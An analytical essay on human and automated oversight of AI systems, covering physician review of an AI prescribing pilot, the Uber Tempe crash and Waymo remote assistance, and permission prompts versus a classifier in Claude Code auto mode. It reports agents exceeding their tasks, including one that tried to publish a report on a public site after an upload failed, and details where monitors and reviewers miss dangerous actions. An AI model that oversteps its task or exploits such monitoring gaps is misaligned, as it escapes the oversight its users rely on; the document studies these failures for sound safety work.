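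Nolla's first stage is a weak test. An AI that errs on 1% of patients has a 37% chance of getting through 100 patients without an error, and a 61% chance of appearing to do so if reviewers catch only half of its errors. A single error also raises the later upper bounds on the error rate, for example from 0.6% to about 0.95% with 500 patients, assuming that reviewers catch every error.

Whether a bound is low enough depends on the harm an error does, L, and the cost of reviewing a case, c. On average, a review prevents harm worth p × d × L. Using the upper bound for p, this is 3L/n, so a cautious health service could stop reviewing every case once

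n > 3L/c.

The catch rate cancels out. Reviewers who miss many errors are more likely to report none, but they also prevent less harm.

If a review costs $10 and an unsuitable acne cream does $300 of harm, 90 patients are enough. If an unsuitable blood thinner does $100,000 of harm on average, 30,000 patients are needed. These amounts are invented and the rule ignores false overrides, but the calculation suggests that Nolla's first stage is about the right length for skin creams, while Doctronic's is far too short for the most dangerous drugs on its list.

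A long run of cases in which reviewers find no errors can therefore show that reviewers add little, but not that the AI is safe. Suppose the AI never asks a patient about recent bleeding. A physician who reads the conversation may see nothing wrong, so reviewers would catch close to none of these errors, however many conversations they read. Access to the patient's full health record might reveal them. In May 2026, Utah examined whether to require such access (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Policy Memorandum*, 2026). Tracking patients' hospital admissions would also help, because it would not depend on what the AI had asked.

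### Rare, severe harms

Doctronic's list includes apixaban and rivaroxaban, two blood thinners that can cause serious bleeding, and flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms in some patients. It also includes antihistamines and vitamin supplements. If most patients take the safer drugs, the overall error rate could be low even if errors with the risky ones were common.

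With about 190 drugs, the first 250 patients average little more than one per drug. If 2% of patients took apixaban, the first stage would include five of them, and the total would reach 25 by the end of the second. Even with no errors among those 25, the upper bound on the error rate for apixaban would be 11%.

The agreement sets the first stage at 250 patients in total, but Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* says that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. That would be a much better safeguard, because blood thinners as a class would then have an upper bound of 1.2%.

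Even 1,250 patients are too few to reliably reveal the rarest harms. If one renewal in 2,000 led to a death, there would be a 53% chance of seeing no such deaths among 1,250 patients. In the second stage, the physician reviews the case after the prescription has gone to the pharmacy, so the patient may already have taken the drug.

Utah could allocate review by risk, as the Swedish trial did. Suppose physicians can review 10% of renewals and catch half the errors they see. If the riskiest drugs make up 10% of renewals and 60% of serious errors, reviewing all renewals of those drugs before issue would stop 30% of serious errors. Reviewing a random 10% of renewals would stop only 5%. Physicians would still need to review a small random sample of the other renewals, in case drugs thought to be safe cause problems.

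Doctronic's AI must already pass complex cases to a physician. In another renewal pilot, with Legion Health, signs of suicidality, mania or pregnancy trigger immediate review by a clinician, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. But these safeguards depend on the AI detecting the danger, whereas a rule that a physician must approve every blood thinner renewal would not.

### When the model changes

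Error-free cases are evidence about the version of the AI that handled them. Physicians judged 31% of the escalations that Doctronic's AI made for clinical reasons to be overly cautious, and co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That could help patients who need their medicine, but the AI would then decide cases that it used to leave to physicians. Although Doctronic's proposal provides for regular updates, it sets the stages of review by number of patients, regardless of which version they used.

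A monthly sample would be slow to reveal an update that went wrong. If physicians sample a share s of renewals and catch a share d of the errors they see, the AI will on average have made

1 / (s × d)

errors by the time they catch the first. With a 5% sample and a catch rate of one half, that is 40 errors. With a 10% sample it is 20. If the errors are rare, reaching that number could take years. If they are common, it could take days, but the monthly review might still come too late for many patients.

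MASAI has the same limitation. It tested version 1.7.0 of the program Transpara (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*) on women screened in 2021 and 2022. Screening programmes that adopt the method now may use a later version.

A mammography programme can partly solve this problem by running the new version on stored images from women whose later diagnoses it already knows, then comparing the two versions' scores before using the new one in patient care. This would show whether the new version gives low scores to cancers that the old one rated as high-risk, but not how radiologists respond to the new version's marks.

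Stored conversations are less useful for testing a prescribing AI. They can show whether a new version makes a different decision when patients give the same answers, but not what patients would have said if it had asked different questions. After a substantial update, physicians would again need to approve new patients' prescriptions before they are issued, starting with the drugs that can do the most harm.

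## Automated driving with a watching driver or a car that asks for help

A person watching an automated car may have only a few seconds to notice a failure, and people are poor at this kind of monitoring. Waymo's driverless taxis have no watcher, request guidance from a remote person in ambiguous situations, and crash much less often than human drivers. That record supports driving without a watcher on the streets it covers, but it doesn't show how much the remote staff contribute. Requesting help also works only where a car can safely wait for the answer.

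### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental driving system was controlling the car, a modified Volvo, and one operator sat at the wheel to watch it. The sequence of events below comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

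| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The system detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The system classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her |
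| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle directly in the car's path, and holds back braking for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The system sounds an alert and starts to slow the car gently |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the wheel, with the car at 39 mph |

The system detected the woman early enough but could not predict where she was going. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it kept treating her as a new object that was either standing still or moving with the traffic.

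Uber had restricted the car's emergency braking because it feared false alarms. If avoiding a collision required very hard braking, the software waited one second to check the hazard and give the operator time to take over, but it did not alert her when that second began. If the crash was unavoidable after that second, the car slowed gently instead of braking hard to soften the impact. Uber later removed the delay and reported no increase in false alarms, though by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

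Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving. The two sets of radar used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise between commands from two systems. Volvo simulated the crash with its braking system on and 20 variations in the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but in a British track test the same model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed sharply before hitting it.

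### Attention and takeover time

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. NTSB investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start braking.

The length of each glance matters more than the total time spent looking away. Suppose a driver can avoid a hazard only by looking up within w seconds of its appearance. During a glance of g seconds, the driver will look up too late for any hazard that appears in the first

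g − w

seconds. If w is one second, 26 glances of one second each carry no such risk. The operator's longest glance, on the same stretch of road about 23 minutes before the crash, lasted 26.5 seconds, and for 25.5 of them she could not have responded in time.

An alert may not solve this problem. Earlier in the trip, the system had warned the operator that it was about to disengage, and she needed three seconds to take control. She might have been faster in an emergency, but Volvo's collision warning would have sounded only 2.5 seconds before impact in the simulation, and Uber's alert came 0.2 seconds before. Volvo's automatic braking did not need the driver to respond.

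Her inattention was extreme, but lapses are common in this kind of work. The report cites experiments on industrial monitoring and air traffic control in which people became complacent about automation, and research showing that people detect a smaller share of failures when failures are rarer. The share they catch therefore tends to fall as the AI improves, even if the failures are no harder to see. The operator had ridden this 11.2-mile route in automated mode 73 times, or about 820 miles.

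The same problem affects partially automated cars, which steer and control their speed but need a driver's constant attention. NTSB investigators found that inattention and overreliance on automation contributed to crashes of such cars in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018. The monotony of supervising these systems can cause attention fatigue, and many drivers trust them too much, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that car insurers fund. Crash investigations can't establish how often attention lapses, though, because they leave out trips on which the driver corrected the car in time.

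Uber made the operator's job harder in late 2017 by cutting the crew of each test car from two people to one so that it could run more cars. Until then, one person had watched the road while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. The remaining operator had to do both, and recording events on a tablet meant looking away from the road.

Uber also had cameras facing its operators but seldom reviewed the footage. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. It had never disciplined the operator in the Tempe crash and had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. The investigators named her failure to monitor the car as the probable cause and Uber's weak oversight as a contributing factor. This division of blame also matters for legal duties of oversight.

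After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and installed a camera that alerts the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. These changes should help people catch more of the software's mistakes, but they also make monitoring cost more. Uber's improvements to the software may have mattered more. When Uber simulated the crash with a later version, the software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact, without help from the operator.

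### How Waymo's cars ask for help

Waymo's remote staff do not watch its cars continuously. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a car requests specific information, a person answers, and the driving software can follow or reject the advice. Senator Markey's office (2026) investigated seven companies that use such staff and describes the staff as intervening when a car meets an uncertain or dangerous situation. For example, a car that detects traffic cones across its lane might ask whether the road is closed.

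Remote help for automated cars resembles referral because the AI chooses which cases go to a person. But in the image-sorting experiment the person's answer replaced the AI's, whereas here the car makes the final decision. Bad advice from a remote person may therefore do no harm, but the car may also fail to follow good advice.

Waymo told Senator Ed Markey that its staff do not drive cars remotely, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Some staff in the United States can prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph to get out of a traffic lane, but they had done so only in training. A separate team, also in the United States, handles more complex tasks such as coordinating with emergency services after a collision.

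In February 2026, about 70 remote staff were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The cars provided more than 400,000 rides a week. The staff worked a total of about 11,760 hours a week, which is less than two minutes per ride even if they were never idle, so nobody was examining the car's decisions for most of each ride.

Waymo's chief safety officer told a Senate hearing that some of these staff work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Senator Markey's office found that staff qualifications, response times and the use of overseas workers varied widely between companies.

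Distance itself adds little delay. Waymo gives a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad, though a poor connection could be much slower. At 45 mph, a car travels 33 feet during a half-second round trip to an overseas centre. If the person there then needs five seconds to understand the scene and answer, the car travels another 330 feet.

A sudden rush of requests could cause longer waits. Suppose a power cut turns off a city's traffic lights and 350 cars ask for help at once. If every answer takes 30 seconds and all 70 staff are free, the last cars wait two minutes before anyone starts on their requests. The wildlife photographs that Bondi and colleagues passed to people could wait overnight, but a car waiting at a junction blocks traffic and may delay an ambulance.

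Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes a woman who called the police after spending 50 minutes stuck behind two Waymo cars at an intersection. Whether the cause was the software, the remote staff or something else, the incident illustrates that a stopped car can leave someone else with a problem to solve.

### Crashes compared with human drivers

Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety has made an independent one. The institute's rates per mile appear in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

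| | Waymo's analysis | Insurance institute's analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, up to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021–2024 |
| Crashes counted | Those with any reported injury | Those a person would typically report to the police |
| Waymo's rate per million miles | 0.67 | 1.28 |
| Human rate per million miles | 3.77 | 4.06 |
| Difference | 82% lower | 68% lower |

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with federal regulators, and human drivers' crashes from police records for the same areas. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury crash rate, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, Waymo's injury crash rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate.

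Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes that cause serious injury or death than the human rate predicts, a reduction of 55. This implies three crashes instead of about 58, a difference far too large to be due to chance. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, describes the method and covers the first 56.7 million miles.

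After IIHS researchers removed duplicate reports and crashes they judged an ordinary driver would not have reported, only 64 driverless Waymo crashes remained. Waymo had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS could not calculate crash rates for other companies because only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage.

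Both analyses compare Waymo with all drivers, including drunk and drowsy ones, rather than with an alert person watching the same car. They also can't show which crashes a watcher would have prevented. The NTSB is still investigating a crash in which a Waymo car hit a student pedestrian, who reported minor injuries.

Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, not freeways. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also note that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance. The results may not hold for roads Waymo adds later.

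Even on these streets, the cars drove all their miles with remote human assistants available to help. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that the question is whether the robotaxi and its remote assistant are acceptably safe in combination. Without the assistants, the cars might crash more often, or they might just get stuck more often.

### When a car can wait for an answer

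In the image-sorting experiment, waiting for a person did no harm. For a car, the referral rule needs another term. As before, s is the AI's estimated chance of being right, L is the harm done by an error and c is the cost of a referral. Let h now be the car's chance of acting correctly once it has advice, and W the expected harm done while it waits. Asking for help is worthwhile only if

(h − s)L > c + W.

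Suppose advice raises a car's chance of acting correctly from 90% to 99%, and an error does $100,000 of harm. The advice is then worth $9,000. On a quiet street, stopping to wait for it might carry a 0.1% chance of a $100,000 crash, so W, the expected harm from waiting, would be only $100. In a fast freeway lane the chance might be 10%. W would then be $10,000, more than the advice is worth, so the car should not stop to ask. These figures are invented, but they show why a car that asks for help also needs a safe place to wait.

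In Tempe, remote advice would have come too late. The software detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, less time than a person would need to understand the scene. But its classification of the woman had been changing for several seconds before that, and a better system could have treated those changes as a sign of uncertainty and slowed the car. Slowing down gives the software, the braking system or a person more time, and it is safe more often than stopping.

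Referral also fails when the car doesn't detect that it needs help. In November 2026, California banned Waymo's cars from its freeways after several incidents. Hogan describes one in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, in which a Waymo car tried to drive past highway police who were weaving across the lanes to hold back traffic. Waymo then suspended freeway driving nationwide and recalled its software to improve how the cars handle closed lanes and intersections where a person is directing traffic.

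Hogan does not mention any request for remote help. If the car made none, this was a confident error like those in the deception and robot-safety tests. A person at the wheel would probably have noticed police cars swerving ahead with their lights on. An attentive watcher can catch such errors because they do not have to wait for a request.

New cities will probably bring more of these cases. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that as Waymo expands to 15 cities and beyond, its cars keep meeting situations they have no script for. An independent safety system can catch some failures without a person watching, as Volvo's braking might have done in Tempe. But emergency braking would not make a car obey a police officer's signals.

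### Separating the watcher from the car

Uber and Waymo differed in much more than whether a person watched the road. In 2018, Uber was testing a prototype on fixed routes with poor safety management. Waymo runs a commercial service with different sensors, more mature software and different streets. The evidence on Uber is a single fatal crash, while the evidence on Waymo is a rate over hundreds of millions of miles. Replacing Uber's operators with remote staff would have made its cars more dangerous, because the software could not predict a pedestrian's path and nobody would have been at the wheel.

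A better test would compare the same cars with and without a watcher. IIHS researchers counted 25 police-reportable crashes involving Waymo cars under human supervision, and the 64 involving driverless ones. But companies don't have to report how many miles they drive under supervision, so the two crash rates can't be compared. Even with the mileage, the comparison could mislead if Waymo uses supervised cars mainly to test new software or learn new streets.

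Waymo could instead randomly assign trips within a city to cars with or without a watcher. At its current rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a trial would need about 150 million miles in total to have a good chance of detecting the effect if watchers halved these crashes. Waymo would cover that distance in about nine months at its February 2026 pace of four million miles a week. If watchers prevented only a fifth of these crashes, the trial would need about a billion miles, or about five years at that pace.

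## Approving a coding agent's actions by hand or by classifier

Unlike a car in traffic, a coding agent can usually stop and wait, so a person can approve each action before it happens. But this check depends on the person's attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 testers each met one dangerous command during a coding session. The testers refused 13.6% of the commands, while an AI classifier blocked 89% of them. That is good evidence for letting software check single actions, but the test did not cover who should set the agent's goals and limits.

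### From permission prompts to auto mode

A coding agent writes software and acts on the user's computer, for example by editing files, running commands and contacting online services. Wu, Wermke and colleagues point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) that some of these actions do harm that never shows in the finished code. A command may delete data, and reading a file may expose a password.

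Claude Code, the agent made by the AI company Anthropic, used to ask for approval before every file change and every command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Users who disliked the interruptions could write rules that always allowed certain commands, or turn the checks off entirely. Auto mode is a compromise between constant prompts and no checks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it works:

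1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check. So do ordinary edits inside the project, which the user can inspect and undo later.
2. A separate AI model, the classifier, examines most other actions before they run. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no and flags anything doubtful.
3. If the first stage flags an action, a second stage reasons about it at greater length and decides whether to block it.
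4. The agent receives the reason for a block and looks for a safer way to do the task, or asks the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence whether it approves an action.

After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user about each action. If no user is there to ask, the agent stops. This is a form of referral triggered by repeated blocks rather than low confidence, so the user is never asked about a dangerous action that the classifier allows.

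Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several paid plans on 14 August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a later version extended this to every plan.

### One dangerous command per tester

A research vendor recruited the 1,053 testers and paid them to take part in a coding study, in an environment built for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. The classifier judged the same commands.

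| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Anthropic reports the figures 143, 937, 800 and 6, and the rest come from subtraction. The figures are consistent with one another and with the percentages in press accounts.

Testers refused six (about 5%) of the 116 commands the classifier allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

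Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic attributes such lapses to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. But fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the misses. If the testers had kept up their early rate, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143. Some of the drop may not be due to fatigue, since the people who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

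There are good reasons to doubt the exact size of the gap. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a wrong approval did them no harm, and a developer guarding a live customer database might check more carefully. Anthropic does not explain how it chose the commands. If they resembled the dangers already listed in the classifier's rules, 89% would overstate the classifier's performance. The company also has a commercial interest in the result, because auto mode lets its models work longer without interruption. But these objections seem too small to reverse a gap of 75 percentage points.

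The independent developer Simon Willison reached a similar view in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). He accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he points to the 11% of commands it missed and wants more independent confirmation. He prefers to run agents where they have no access to data or tools that could do harm.

### Safe actions blocked and dangerous ones allowed

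As with human reviewers, the harmful commands the classifier catches have to be weighed against the harmless ones it blocks. Anthropic doesn't report how often the classifier blocked harmless commands in the tester study, or how often the testers refused them.

The earlier article on how auto mode works reports that the classifier blocked 0.4% of the safe actions in a sample of 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5%, so the second stage cleared about 95% of the false alarms. But the second stage also raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% comes from only 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

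Suppose 10,000 actions include 10 dangerous ones. At these rates, the classifier would stop about eight of them and block about 40 safe actions. Blocking a safe action does far less harm than missing a dangerous one, since the agent usually just has to try once more, while a missed action might wipe a database.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected that the action was dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. A request to tidy something up, for example, doesn't necessarily permit deleting it. Anthropic calls auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" when the stakes are high.

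*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an outside test of this weakness, gave an early version of auto mode 128 requests, many deliberately vague. One was to cancel "stale" computing jobs when other people's jobs had similar names. Auto mode allowed 81% of the 142 unsafe actions that followed and blocked 20% of the 111 safe ones. The researchers stress that these rates are not comparable with the 17% from ordinary work. The test didn't have people judge the same actions, so it can't show whether they would have done better. But human approval is probably most useful in such cases, because the person who made the request knows which jobs they meant, while the classifier has to infer this.

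Anthropic also worked with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, which attacked the classifier with invented examples. The classifier missed 12% of those attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

The evidence from real use is weaker. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The share also depends on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flag. Suppose six sessions per thousand are harmful in each mode, and all six are flagged. If the systems flag 100 sessions per thousand in one mode and 250 in the other, the shares are 6% and 2.4%.

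### Human approval with better prompts

People have done much better than 13.6% in other experiments. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user has told an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file. The file contains the raw invoices, but nobody could tell from that request alone, because the recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary.

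Volunteers who saw an ordinary prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests. A second group saw the user's original instruction, the earlier steps and a sentence stating what the action would do, and approved 24%. A third group saw the same facts as a plain log and approved 33%, so most of the improvement came from having the facts rather than from how they were displayed. The difference between the second and third groups could be due to chance.

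The fuller display led to better decisions, but it also raised refusals of safe requests from 8% with the ordinary prompt to 14%, and the median decision time from 16 seconds to 33. At that speed, a developer would spend 55 minutes answering the prompts in a session with 100 of them.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond the task. People who decided on every action themselves blocked 59.6% of these.

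In a second group, an AI model let some actions through and referred the others to the participants. It referred all seven of the actions that went too far, but people still approved 46% of them. Some of those approvals were reasonable. More than four in five people in both groups allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that action, the group that reviewed every action themselves blocked about 68% of the others that went too far.

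| Reviewer | Test | Dangerous or unwanted actions stopped | Safe actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Anthropic, planted commands | 14% | Not reported |
| People | Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 45% | 8% |
| People | Yan, approving every action | 60% | 6% |
| People | Hossain and colleagues, fuller display | 76% | 14% |
| Classifier | Ji and colleagues, ambiguous requests | 19% | 20% |
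| Classifier | Anthropic, real cases | 83% | 0.4% |
| Classifier | Anthropic, planted commands | 89% | Not reported |

Catch rates vary for both people and the classifier, and only the planted-command test gave them the same cases. In the two outside experiments with people, 50% and 39% of requests were for unsafe or unwanted actions. Anthropic's testers saw only one such action in a whole session, which is closer to ordinary work, so their 14% catch rate is the better guide to routine approval. The higher catch rates in the outside experiments suggest what people can do when they are alert and well informed.

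### Whether people review plans better than actions

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. The company takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many people click without reading.

An approval rate alone can't show how well reviewers catch dangerous actions. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. The planted commands are much better evidence, because every approval of one was a mistake.

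Developers' own accounts also suggest that many do not read permission requests closely. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) report that 47.7% of the software practitioners they surveyed said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve them by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

Developers who carefully review their agents' code don't necessarily review the agents' actions carefully. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers, about half of whom carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these careful reviewers, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance.

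The 39% rejection rate suggests that people engage more with plans, but it does not measure how often they catch dangerous steps. A plan gives users more to disagree with, and they may reject it simply to ask for a different design. To find out whether people notice more danger in plans, researchers would have to plant dangerous steps in them, as Anthropic did with commands.

Users would probably notice more of certain problems when reviewing a plan than when responding to prompts, because they know what they want and can compare it with what the agent intends. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they step in because the agent has misunderstood the task or is heading in the wrong direction, while only 34% said they do so because it is about to run a risky command. Users also see far fewer plans than prompts, so reading each one carefully is practical.

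Checking an agent's work at a few points during a task may also help. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 48 people supervised agents and repaired their mistakes. They finished 13.5% sooner with checkpoints during the task than with a single one at the end, and 81% preferred working this way. The experiment did not measure whether the checkpoints prevented harm. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) mentions a commercial example, the coding agent Devin, which asks for approval of its plan and later of the finished code.

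Approving a plan can't replace a check on each action, because an agent may depart from the plan when something goes wrong. In one incident inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but the classifier blocked it. A plan to upload the report would have looked harmless.

Users may still do better to reject a whole approach when reviewing the agent's plan. A user who refuses a command may object only to that command, or may also want the agent not to pursue the same result by other means. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems let users say which they mean.

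### How experienced users supervise agents

People change how they supervise an agent as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions from before auto mode existed. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between an instruction and the agent's next stop.

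Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving every action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, since someone who approves each action can refuse at the prompt and seldom needs to interrupt. But The Decoder reads the same figures more sceptically, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Monitoring also requires steady attention, which drivers of automated cars often fail to maintain.

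The interruptions are weak evidence that people catch dangerous actions. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%). Some interrupted because they had enough help to continue alone.

The agent also stops on its own to ask questions. According to the study's summary, which Kostov reposted in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, it does so on the most complex tasks more than twice as often as people interrupt it. The body of the study instead reports that the agent asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupt it.

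Both versions suggest that the agent responds to difficulty, which is useful. But it stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 11% of stops were to get approval before acting. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

### Goals, limits and exceptions

When automated checks cover individual actions, people still decide what an agent should do and what it must never do. In a study of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic found that people already make most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude makes most of the decisions about how. According to Anthropic's documentation, users of auto mode can set rules that forbid an action or require a prompt, and these rules apply before the classifier checks the action. Organisations can also specify which outside services they trust.

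People don't necessarily set such limits well. A third group in Yan's experiment wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The share of unwanted actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who decided on each action individually.

The rules were weak mainly because people avoided deciding in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which turned most decisions back into prompts, and then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. The 16 "never" rules blocked all 31 unwanted actions they covered. Some people in this group joined after random assignment had ended, so the comparison between groups is less reliable than the count of what each rule did.

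Requiring human approval for only the most serious actions could keep a person involved without bringing back constant prompts. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It estimated in its usage study that only 0.8% of actions by agents using its models through other companies' software were irreversible. If that share held in a coding session with 500 actions, asking about only the irreversible ones would produce four prompts. At 33 seconds each, a careful reader would need just over two minutes to review them, compared with more than four and a half hours for all 500.

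Fewer prompts may not be enough, because Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. The four prompts would also need to show the user's original instruction and what the action would do, as the fuller display did in Hossain and colleagues' experiment.

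## Paying people to check an AI that is rarely wrong

Reviewers paid for correct results have less reason to check an AI's work as the AI improves, because checking changes the result less often. Planting errors in the work could restore that reason at modest cost, but the researchers who proved this tested it only on simulated reviewers. Liability and reputation can also motivate reviewers if someone traces missed errors back to them.

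Most experiments avoid this problem because the AI in them is often wrong. In the image-sorting experiment, people earned five cents per correct answer and the AI got 23% of the pictures wrong, so paying attention soon earned them more. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) set their AI's error rate at 10%, 30% or 50% in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. Someone who reviews scans or benefit decisions for a living may see one error in hundreds of cases. They may also have a daily quota and earn the same salary whether or not they find the error. Their employer can count the cases they finish but can't see how carefully they checked them.

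### The contracting paradox

The pay needed to keep reviewers vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable, according to Knowledge at Wharton's account of *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox*, a 2025 paper by Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon. A firm may therefore decide not to pay for vigilant review even when it would produce the best results. It might instead delay adopting the better AI, automate fully and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps reviewers engaged.

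Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general result. In their model, a reviewer chooses an effort level e between 0 and 1. Effort has a cost c(e), in time or concentration, and produces a catch rate q(e). As before, p is the AI's error rate. The model assumes no false overrides, so the final output is right with probability

1 − p(1 − q(e)).

In a simple case, the catch rate equals effort, effort costs e²/2, and the firm pays R for each correct output. The reviewer's expected gain is then R(1 − p + pe) − e²/2. A little more effort adds to expected pay at the rate Rp and to the cost at the rate e, so the reviewer chooses

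e = Rp.

For the reviewer to keep catching half of the AI's errors, R has to rise as p falls:

| AI's error rate | Reward per correct output | Expected pay per task at e = 0.5 | Expected pay per task with no checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 4.75 | 4.50 |
| 1% | 50 | 49.75 | 49.50 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 499.75 | 499.50 |

In every row, checking adds only 0.25 to the reviewer's pay. The rest is payment for answers the AI got right by itself. *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) finds a similar effect in a model of investment, where better AI makes a project more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks.

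Suppose each missed error costs the firm 1,000. At an error rate of 0.1%, catching half of the errors saves 0.50 per task, which is more than the 0.125 that the effort costs the reviewer. But a firm that pays per correct output would spend almost 500 per task to get this review, so it would do better to automate.

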